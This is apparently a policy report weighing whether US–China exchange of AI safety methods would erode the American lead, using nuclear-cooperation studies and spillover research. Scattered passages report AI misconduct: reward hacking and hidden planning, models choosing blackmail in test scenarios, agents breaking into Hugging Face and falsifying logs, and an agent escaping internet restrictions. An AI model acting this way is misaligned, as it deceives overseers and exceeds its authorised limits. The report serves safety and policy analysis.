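Ding's findings point to a problem with sharing complex safety methods. It requires long, close contact between experts, which also spreads tacit knowledge about other subjects. The trust that made cooperation with Russia possible would have been riskier with China, which had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, compared with Russia's 715 and America's more than 1,000. Hecker makes the same comparison and notes that the Americans and Russians worked as peers, whereas China would have had more to learn.

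A recipient needs enough skill to use what it hears, so a large gap does not always mean a large transfer. China's rocket engineers could act on a hint about their guidance system because they had built it themselves. A country without rocket engineers would have gained nothing from the same hint. Competent followers with a specific weakness are therefore likely to gain most from a conversation, while complete beginners need equipment and training like that provided by civilian nuclear programmes to states without weapons.

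The donor can partly control complexity and closeness by choosing what to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws that lesson from the locks and suggests that risk management and incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical methods. Incident reports can still be revealing. The Long March reviews investigated accidents, and the explanation of what had gone wrong was the part useful to China.

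## Statistical studies of civilian nuclear assistance

The nuclear locks, the rocket reviews and the reactor sale each involved only a few countries, so one unusual case could change the conclusion. Civilian nuclear assistance is the largest exchange of technology for restraint that governments have tried, and the only one with enough cases for statistics. Since the 1950s, the United States and other suppliers have helped dozens of countries with reactors, fuel and training, usually on condition that the recipients did not use the help to build bombs.

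### The bargain and its inspectors

From 1946 to 1954 the United States refused to share nuclear technology. James Acton calls this strategy "develop and deny" in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach, Atoms for Peace, in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. American companies have since sold reactors abroad under conditions such as international inspection.

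The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this approach a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to exchanging it. The five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Stafford and Trager based their model on this bargain.

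Inspectors rely heavily on accounting. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant, for example, has to equal the amount that leaves it in product and waste, so a shortfall may mean that someone has diverted material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. In a plant that handled 800 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent would equal that amount. Inspectors can therefore offer only statistical confidence that nothing is missing, and they cannot physically stop a government from taking the material. Acton notes that people often compare the system to a burglar alarm.

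Suppliers have shared enrichment and reprocessing technology much less freely than other nuclear technology. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, so both can produce material for bombs. Acton counts 71 states, plus Taiwan, with significant nuclear activities, but only 15 with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Even the United States and France run centrifuges from Urenco, a European consortium, under a "black box" arrangement that keeps the operator from learning the design's classified details.

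In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more countries might get the bomb within a decade. Only nine countries have it today, according to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni et al., 2021). The treaty is probably part of the reason, but Kennedy's forecast may have been too gloomy, and American promises to defend allies also gave many countries less reason to want a bomb.

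### Studies that link assistance to weapons

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the broadest study, covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. It found a link even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

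In 1974, for example, India tested a nuclear explosive that it had made using a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. Both countries had supplied India under agreements for peaceful use.

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig studied a much narrower kind of help: enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. He found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they were better able to make them, whether through foreign help or their own industry. According to his article *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), France gave Israel help of this kind from 1959 to 1965, and Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967.

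In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow linked the IAEA's technical aid on the fuel cycle to a higher likelihood of nuclear proliferation, according to Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). The fuel cycle includes the steps that turn uranium into fuel and deal with it after use. The IAEA, which also inspects for weapons programmes, may therefore have made some of those programmes easier.

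If Fuhrmann is right, almost any nuclear cooperation carries some risk, but if the danger comes mainly from the transfers that Kroenig studied, suppliers can share most of the technology and withhold a few parts. Christoph Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the same journal as his article. Robert Trager (2022) writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that most experts want some system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons but disagree about whether the existing one has done more harm than good.

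### Miller's test of nuclear power

Miller asked whether countries with nuclear power were more likely to start a weapons programme. His data contain one record per country per year from 1954 to 2000. The numbers of new programmes in the table were calculated from his percentages.

| Country's situation that year | Records | New weapons programmes | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
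| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |

If reactors under construction are counted, nuclear power appears to more than double the risk of a new weapons programme. But the 780 records include four new programmes, and at the other countries' rate they would have included between one and two, so the difference comes from two or three programmes. One of the four is Iran's, which began during the war with Iraq, when work on the country's only power reactor had stopped. Leaving out Iran raises the p-value in a simple model from 0.09 to 0.26, well short of statistical significance. The single programme in the last row is Argentina's, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

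Rich industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs, so Miller also controlled for wealth and industrial capacity. With these controls, nuclear power, including reactors under construction, raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by an estimated 40 percent, but this effect was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. Further models controlled for trade, type of government, rivalries, recent conflicts and nuclear-armed allies. Across nine models, seven estimates of nuclear power's effect were negative, and none differed clearly from zero.

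The data include only 15 new programmes, so these tests could easily miss a moderate effect. Miller accepts that their statistical power is limited, but argues that a strong positive effect would not produce mostly negative estimates. His results are good evidence that power stations don't usually lead to bombs, but much weaker evidence that they make no difference.

### Why Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right

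Miller studied reactors and Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements, many of which never led to a reactor. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data agreed to cooperate on nuclear power but did not start building a power station. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) appear in Miller's list of countries that sought nuclear weapons without an energy programme. If these five signed their agreements before seeking weapons, they support both Fuhrmann's conclusion about assistance and Miller's conclusion about nuclear power.

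Fuhrmann's broader measure is more relevant to AI, because exchanging safety methods would involve training and joint research rather than power stations. It is also harder to interpret, because a brief promise of contact and the start of a large industry each count as one agreement. The number of agreements is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge moved.

Small coding choices matter even more in studies of whether a weapons programme succeeds. Miller compares 17 programmes, seven of which produced a bomb. North Korea is hard to classify because an international consortium started building it a power reactor in 2002 but stopped the following year. The table shows how the success rates change with North Korea's classification and with whose list of programmes Miller uses.

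| List of weapons programmes | North Korea counted as | Success with nuclear power | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Way | Without nuclear power | 44% | 37.5% |
| Christopher Way | With nuclear power | 50% | 29% |
| Philipp Bleek | Without nuclear power | 50% | 60% |
| Philipp Bleek | With nuclear power | 55% | 50% |

Reclassifying one country can triple the apparent advantage of nuclear power on Way's list and reverse its apparent disadvantage on Bleek's. None of these comparisons can settle whether nuclear power helps a weapons programme succeed.

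### Countries that wanted both

A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian nuclear help, so assistance and weapons programmes could be strongly correlated even if the help had no effect. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want a bomb, and half of those 10 start a weapons programme whether or not they get help. If 8 of the 10 receive civilian assistance, along with 30 of the other 90, then 4 of the 38 countries with assistance start a programme, compared with 1 of the 62 without. Assistance would appear to multiply the risk by more than six.

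Sweden, for example, designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for nuclear weapons. Miller tries to reduce the problem by comparing each country's reactors with its decision about nuclear weapons a year later, but a government may want a bomb for decades before it acts.

Suppliers' choices can bias the results too. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that suppliers favour their allies and their enemies' enemies, and that democracies favour other democracies. An ally under American protection may have less need for a bomb, while an enemy's enemy in a dangerous region may have more need for one. Suppliers may also turn away countries they suspect of seeking a bomb, which would make assistance look safer than it is.

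In the 1970s the United States fully or partly blocked exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or secured stricter safeguards on them. The record therefore shows what happened when suppliers watched for misuse and often intervened. Miller suggests that fear of nuclear power may have been partly self-defeating, because it led governments to create controls that limited the danger.

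### How cooperation exposed and restrained recipients

Nuclear power programmes make secret weapons work easier to notice because they involve foreign suppliers, inspectors and visible buildings. Miller used data from Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount on 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries' weapons programmes. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments of countries with a power reactor operating or under construction, and in 52 percent of assessments of countries without one.

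Assessments of countries with nuclear power were only slightly more accurate, however (37 percent were correct, against 33 percent for other countries), because analysts overestimated the weapons programme in almost half of them. Closer contact in AI might likewise reduce the risk of a surprise breakout but increase the risk of false alarms, which could lead a government to abandon an agreement that its rival was keeping.

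Countries seeking nuclear weapons faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had nuclear power and 9 percent if they did not. Those with nuclear power also had more to lose from sanctions. By the early 1960s Swedish officials had found that buying cheap enriched fuel from the United States made more financial sense than using the natural uranium that suited a weapons programme, but it would bring American inspections. In 1977 most of the Taiwanese officials at a meeting on American demands wanted to accept them, because they expected nuclear plants to supply half of Taiwan's electricity and Washington controlled the fuel.

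Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, but both also depended on the United States for their defence, so the threat to their fuel supply was only one source of pressure. US pressure was much less effective on India and Pakistan. Washington imposed sanctions on both in the late 1970s but waived them when other foreign policy aims seemed more important, and both eventually built nuclear arsenals.

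### The ability to build a bomb and the decision to build one

Studies that count weapons programmes can miss large gains in a country's nuclear capability. Suppose foreign help cuts a country's catch-up time, the time it would need to build a bomb, from ten years to three. If its government doesn't want a weapon and never starts a programme, these studies will record no effect.

Japan roughly fits this example. It has run a large nuclear power industry and extracted plutonium from used fuel, but has not pursued a bomb. Miller thinks the industry is one reason, because a weapons programme could cut off its supply of imported uranium. American protection and public opposition to nuclear weapons also matter.

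Montgomery argues in *Stop Helping Me*, one of the critiques that Miller cites, that assistance can also hold a nuclear programme back. A country that receives machines without the tacit knowledge to run them may spend years trying to make them work, when its engineers might have learned more by building something simpler. This obstacle would do little to protect the American lead in AI, because Chinese laboratories already know how to train and run advanced models.

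### What happened to the gap

The gap in civilian nuclear technology narrowed considerably. Acton lists seven countries whose companies sell power reactors abroad, and four of them (China, France, Japan and South Korea) use designs that incorporate American technology. South Korea gave up its weapons programme and became a competitor to the American reactor industry. The exchange brought its underlying ability closer to that of the United States, while the treaty preserved the gap in weapons.

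The treaty could preserve that gap because reactors and bombs require partly different facilities. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without learning to enrich uranium. Mark Hibbs writes in Squassoni's collection that the IAEA has never concluded that a state diverted plutonium for a bomb from a power reactor under its inspection. AI has no equally clear boundary between civilian and military uses.

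Most recipients also started far behind their suppliers, with no reactors and few trained engineers, so help could move them a long way without threatening the American position. China is only months behind in AI, so even a small transfer could have more effect on which of the two powers leads. The nuclear studies measure whether a country began or completed a weapons programme, not how close its arsenal came to the leading power's.

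Suppliers also rarely gave their most sensitive technology to a close rival. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig finds that governments are more likely to provide it when it would constrain an enemy and less likely when it would threaten themselves. The Soviet Union's help to China comes closest to being an exception. Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960 as the alliance broke down, but China kept what it had learned and tested a bomb four years later.

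The Soviet withdrawal shows a limit on using technology as leverage. A supplier can stop delivering fuel, which a reactor will eventually run out of, but cannot take back training. Similarly, an American government that gave China access to computing power in return for keeping a safety rule could later cut off that access, but if it taught Chinese engineers a method, they could keep using it after the agreement ended.

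## What AI safety research would teach a rival

Before a leading power teaches a rival a safety method, it has to judge how much the method would also help the rival build stronger AI. Capability spillover, the gain in a system's general ability that comes as a by-product of safety research, varies greatly between methods. Teaching a method that the rival can already read about changes the gap little, whatever its spillover.

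### Four risks and four areas of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four ways joint safety research could go wrong. It could advance the global frontier, making the strongest systems more dangerous. It could advance a rival's capabilities more than one's own. It could expose sensitive information, for example if a study of AI-assisted hacking required details of a country's networks. And it could give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

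Only the risk of advancing a rival more than oneself directly concerns the gap. A discovery that lifts both powers by 3 points raises the frontier but does not change the gap.

Bucknall and colleagues then apply the four risks to four areas of research: verification methods, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They consider verification methods relatively suitable because these mostly confirm a claim that someone has already made. Confirming that a company used a particular dataset requires much less access to the model than finding out what data it learned from. Proving how much compute a training run used also doesn't improve the resulting model.

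Some safety work is riskier to share with a rival. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, might reveal properties of the system that its developers didn't know about. Checks built into chips may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and inspectors in a data centre could see how its owner protects it. A partner who helps to design a verification method could also build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

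Shared protocols, such as risk thresholds or a common definition of an AI incident, also teach a rival little, since they mostly contain what both sides already know. Their main weakness is political, because governments and companies can use standards to favour their own products.

Infrastructure is harder to share safely. Software for safety experiments can often run other experiments too, and a shared computing cluster could train dangerous models. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival would struggle to gain a large advantage unnoticed on a shared system. But this applies only to work done on that system, and the rival could use what it learned there on its own machines. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, range from harmless to very sensitive.

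These are structured expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned through each combination of risk and area but did not measure how far any past exchange had advanced a rival. They left the benefits of each area for later research, so their ranking shows where cooperation looks least risky rather than where it would do most good.

Many researchers on both sides share the general view. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew on a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It compares AI with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information. Its examples of research worth sharing include some verification methods and risk standards, but that list cites Bucknall, so it isn't an independent finding.

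### What each technique would transfer

The best-known method with a large spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict these choices. If the second model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that people will prefer A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, the same kind of curve that CAISI uses to score models. The developers then train the original model to give higher-scoring answers.

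A model trained on people's preferences learns to refuse dangerous requests if they prefer refusals, and to write better code if they prefer better code. In results OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained with this method to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. The method made the model much more useful, although it lowered scores on some standard language tests.

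Teaching China the basic method today would transfer almost nothing, because the method is public and Chinese laboratories already use it. The unpublished part is the practical knowledge of how to instruct the people who compare answers, which of their judgements to discard, and how to notice that a model has learned to get high scores without doing the task. Engineers would pick up much of this only by working together.

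Researchers call that last problem reward hacking. Song and colleagues describe a system that found ways to pass a developer's programming tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to plan such tricks, it learned to hide its plans. Fixing reward hacking would make the system both more honest and better at programming, so safety and capability are almost impossible to separate here.

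A rival can learn how to improve its models from tests for dangerous capabilities. To find out the worst a model could do, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use can also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, models do much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". This instruction is useful to testers, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the standing instructions for some reasoning models now include it. A rival needs no tacit knowledge to copy these four words.

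Sharing a safety test can also teach a rival how to build the ability it measures. A hacking test with automatic scoring contains tasks and a way to recognise success, which a developer also needs to train a model to hack. RAND gives this as a reason for caution. Governments could exchange results and keep the tasks to themselves, or run tests in a secure environment that hides the questions from the developer and the model's parameters from the tester. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk.

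Interpretability research examines the inner workings of a model to find out how it produces its answers. RAND warns that this research has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips. A probable example is H3, a design that Stanford researchers published in 2022. Researchers at Anthropic had found that language models contain small circuits that locate an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The Stanford team tested for this ability while developing H3, which needs less computing for long texts. Both groups published their work, so Chinese engineers could use it without any technology exchange. Chinese researchers also work on interpretability, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported in early 2025.

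Safeguards against misuse include filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. A filter doesn't make the model more capable, but its details are sensitive because they help an attacker defeat it, as was true of complex nuclear locks. A rival that knew the weak points of an American filter could extract dangerous answers or collect material for distillation. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could agree on general standards for protecting model weights while keeping their security systems secret, as they already do with encryption.

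Incident reports can be useful with little explanation, but the more they explain, the more they can help a rival develop its own AI. Other developers can learn what to look for from a brief warning that a model escaped its test environment. If the report also explains in full the training error behind the escape and how engineers corrected it, it could save a rival weeks of work, much as the rocket reviews of the 1990s may have done.

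The table summarises these judgements, which are as rough as those about the nuclear and rocket transfers.

| Technique | Is a description enough? | Already public? | Likely help to a rival's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | For the basic method, but not for doing it well | Mostly | Little from the basics, more from working together |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Often, and a rival can copy the tasks | General methods, but not the most sensitive tasks | Small from results, possibly large from tasks and tricks |
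| Interpretability | For findings, but research skill takes practice | Mostly, apart from companies' internal work | Usually small, occasionally large |
| Safeguards against misuse | For the general design | Partly | Small, but details help attackers |
| Incident reports | Yes | Rarely in full | Small from a warning, larger from a full explanation |
| Verification methods | For rules and procedures, less so for hardware | Partly, and many are still undeveloped | Small, unless inspections expose secrets |

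### Attempts to measure the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to separate safety from capability with data, before most of today's models existed. In *Safetywashing*, they examined whether developers could present a more capable model as a safer one. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

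| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written tricks to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

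Around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. The tests in the first three rows correlated with the capability score at least as strongly as capability tests correlated with one another (67.5 percent on average). As the last row shows, a more capable model isn't automatically safer, because it may answer more truthfully but also know more about weapons.

Later studies of newer models find a weaker or less stable connection between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how readily it takes dangerous actions, and that some of the most capable models were among the most likely to take them. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to everyday situations, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding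 harm.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that such results can easily change with the models tested and the way they are scored. Across 21 models, those with more knowledge of science and other subjects were more likely to choose blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). When the group was expanded to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the link may not really have weakened. On one test of whether models recognise unsafe behaviour, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when the score counted both safe and unsafe cases, but 0.16 when it counted only the safe ones.

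### Why a correlation does not measure spillover

These studies test whether more capable models do better on safety tests, but the catch-up argument depends on whether safety methods make models more capable. Ren and colleagues found that the capability score closely followed training compute. A rich company can afford more compute and a larger safety team, so its models could do well on both capability and safety tests even if its safety work added nothing to capability.

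A correlation between rankings can also miss a spillover. If every developer adopted a safety method that also added 3 points to its model's capability score, all the models would improve, but their order and the correlation would stay the same. A low correlation therefore doesn't mean that a method is harmless to share.

A better experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with the safety method and one without, and compare them on both kinds of test. Ren and colleagues mention holding the model constant as an existing norm, but say researchers often don't follow it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, comes closer to this comparison, concluding that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability more than a general rise in capability would predict. Some safety gains therefore don't depend on making models more capable, although this finding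 doesn't show how much the training affected capability.

Even the two-copy experiment would miss some spillovers. It could not have predicted that a discovery about copying circuits would help someone design a more efficient model. It might also understate what a company can do with a safer system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems (difficulties in making AI behave as its developers intend) could slow progress, because a laboratory can't make good use of an uncontrollable system for research. Two copies could then get the same test scores even though the laboratory trusted only one to run experiments unsupervised. If alignment problems were holding back both powers, a working control method could help the follower more than a large shipment of chips. This is still conjecture, but it is the strongest reason to expect the spillover from safety research to grow.

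### RAND's caution and Sheehan's test

Such examples are one reason RAND's January 2025 commentary favors non-technical subjects, such as how to run a safety institute. Another is that China might use more reliable AI in its armed forces, much as a driver may go faster in a car with seatbelts and brakes. Even if Chinese researchers would soon discover most American methods on their own, RAND argues, a lead of a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

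That answer is sound for unpublished methods that would take months to rediscover. It doesn't apply to basic RLHF or published interpretability research, both of which RAND also uses as examples. It also doesn't show how many months a particular secret would save a rival.

Sheehan would allow more technical exchange if it improves safety much more than capability, as in his example of a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If an exchange looks too risky, he would move the conversation to general approaches to testing, which is close to RAND's advice. His test is a reasonable rule of thumb for rejecting obviously bad exchanges, but it is hard to apply to less clear cases.

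The two percentages measure different things, and neither has a fixed meaning. On Epoch AI's index, a 2 percent gain for a model with about 150 points is 3 points, or more than two and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If the 2 percent instead refers to the length of hacking task a model can complete, it equals about four days of progress at the pace AISI measured. An American official's decision on the exchange could therefore depend on which scale is used.

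The meaning of "safer" is even less clear. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed how 134 models performed on eight safety tests and found that the tests measured three separate abilities. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous, so a model could become "25 percent safer" on a refusal test partly by becoming less useful. Governments care about the chance of a real disaster, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces it. A 25 percent cut would lower a 4 percent risk by one percentage point, but a 0.4 percent risk by only a tenth of a point. As with nuclear locks, heavier use could also cancel the gain.

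Sheehan's figures also don't show who gains the capability. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and a method adds 3 points to any power that doesn't have it yet.

| Who has the method before the exchange | Gap after the exchange |
|---|---|
| Only the leader | 5 points |
| Neither, and they develop it together | 8 points |
| Only the follower | 11 points |

The method is equally safe and equally useful in all three cases, so Sheehan's test would give the same answer each time. A leader that cares about relative gains would not, because it would also weigh the effect on its lead. Suppose sharing a method reduces the leader's expected losses from the follower's accidents by L and shortens its lead by m months, each worth v in the same unit as L. Sharing is worthwhile when L is greater than mv. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for any real method, but methods that are already public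 should be the easiest to share, because m is close to zero and even a small gain in safety would justify sharing them.

### What the leader could learn

The leader also gains if the follower makes a useful discovery. RAND and Sheehan both think the United States is ahead in technical safety research, but Sheehan expects that some future breakthroughs could come from China. In an early example from 2023, researchers at Peking University published Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score an answer's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness, so that developers can raise the first score while limiting the second. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in October on another example, DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking. An American laboratory that adopted a better method against reward hacking than its own would get a safer and more capable model, and could apply the method with far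 more compute.

Incident reporting is one part of Chinese regulation that Americans could learn from. All three Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined in 2025 required some form of it. American officials who want a similar system could learn what companies report, and what they leave out, without giving away any technology.

Much of this learning already takes place between scientists. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. In AI research as a whole, pairs of American and Chinese authors account for the largest share of international co-authorship, about 12.4 percent, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).

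These counts measure contact but not which way knowledge moved. A joint paper might combine an American idea with Chinese experiments or the reverse, and the researchers may share far more in conversation than they publish. Nationality is also a poor guide to who benefits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites studies of leading AI papers which found that researchers originally from China contribute at least as much to American AI research as those from the United States. Most large AI models now use residual networks, which a team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced in 2015 to train much deeper neural networks. This capability research reached American companies quickly because the team worked for one and published its results.

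This open channel may be narrowing. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes strains between the two research communities after a dispute over NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on its organising committee, wrote that Chinese researchers could not always depend on rules made by others. If the two communities publish and meet separately, each will know less about the other's methods, so both will learn more from an official safety exchange than they would today.

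## AI rules, company pauses and US–China talks so far

Between 2023 and 2026, American companies paused some of their training, China and the European Union introduced AI laws, and American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI risks. These events are rough natural experiments because each changed what one side did while its rivals carried on. The evidence from them is weak, since chip supplies, budgets and training methods were also changing, and most of the restraint was brief or partial.

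### Pauses inside American companies

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. According to VOA, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

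| Company | Period in 2026 | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Riskier reinforcement learning, and outside tests of hacking ability |
| OpenAI | From late September, with no end date | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
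| OpenAI | October | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the wider September pause, which came after an agent in training got past internet restrictions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

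The August pauses were too short to show up in any index. Epoch AI has measured frontier progress at 14 points a year, so even a complete two-week standstill would set progress back by about half a point, and Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scored 167 on the index, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored thirteen months earlier, which is slightly faster than the usual pace. But most of Astra's training probably took place before the pauses, so any slowdown would appear in later models.

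The September pause could matter more because it covered more work and OpenAI tied its end to new safeguards instead of a date. But a long pause at one company changes the national gap only if no other company in the same country can take its place. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and a week later the model led Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic had trained it before OpenAI's pause, so the pause did not cause the model's success, but that success shows that the American frontier no longer depended on OpenAI alone.

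Withholding a finished model narrows the gap between the models that the public can use, but the developer still has the stronger system, and rivals cannot distill it. Public tests could therefore show China catching up while Chinese laboratories were losing one of their sources of knowledge.

Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). This is the outsider problem applied to a single company, which doubts that stopping helps if a rival just behind it continues. The change shows that Anthropic expected a pause to set it back when rivals were close, but not by how much.

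### Laws that bind one side

The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages from 2024 and covers any company that offers AI in Europe, wherever it is based. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers have had to assess the dangers of such models, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

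Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is well above that threshold and the almost equally capable DeepSeek-V3.2 is below it, so the American model faces heavier duties. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is also above the threshold, and European officials can apply these duties to smaller models too. The duties cost little compared with a large training run and don't limit how capable a model may become. American scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising at about their usual pace after the duties began.

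The delays to the Act are even weaker evidence about the gap. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mostly concern uses such as hiring or medical devices, so postponing them has little effect on frontier training.

China's rules are the closest thing to a test of what happens when only the trailing country restrains itself. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to control their content, and many have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research and systems that the public cannot use. While these rules were in force, China's lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to between four and eight months in most 2026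 measurements. The rules evidently did not stop China from narrowing the gap, though it might have done so faster without them. Newer rules on humanlike chatbots, in force since July 2026, led ByteDance and Alibaba to withdraw some products, according to the South China Morning Post, but such rules can hurt a company's business without weakening its best model.

Requiring models to be reviewed before release could affect the gap more directly. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article from May 2026, considers what would happen if only Washington required such reviews for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. American releases would slow and Chinese models would catch up faster, so Washington would want China to adopt similar reviews.

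Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind American ones and every new American model must wait two months for approval before release. The lag between released models falls to four months, but the lag between the best systems inside the laboratories stays at six months if American researchers can keep using and improving a model while it awaits approval. If both governments impose the same wait, both lags stay at six months.

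### Amodei's proposal and the objection from Washington

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry and proposed three steps: companies would first let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, then coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested the industry did not need to slow down together.

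Evaluators inside a laboratory need not slow its work, so the first step would probably not change the gap. The second could narrow it, because American companies can coordinate before China agrees to anything. Amodei's plan relies on the third step to bring in China. According to Geopolitechs, he estimated in the spring that Chinese systems might be six to twelve months behind Mythos. If American companies then halved their speed and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies would catch up in twelve to twenty-four months, or later if they depended heavily on American knowledge. American companies could therefore slow down together for roughly that long before they needed an agreement with Beijing to stay ahead.

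Amodei has also argued for strict controls on chip exports to China. The controls preserve a lead that could give American companies more time to be cautious, but they may also make Chinese officials less willing to join a slowdown led by the United States.

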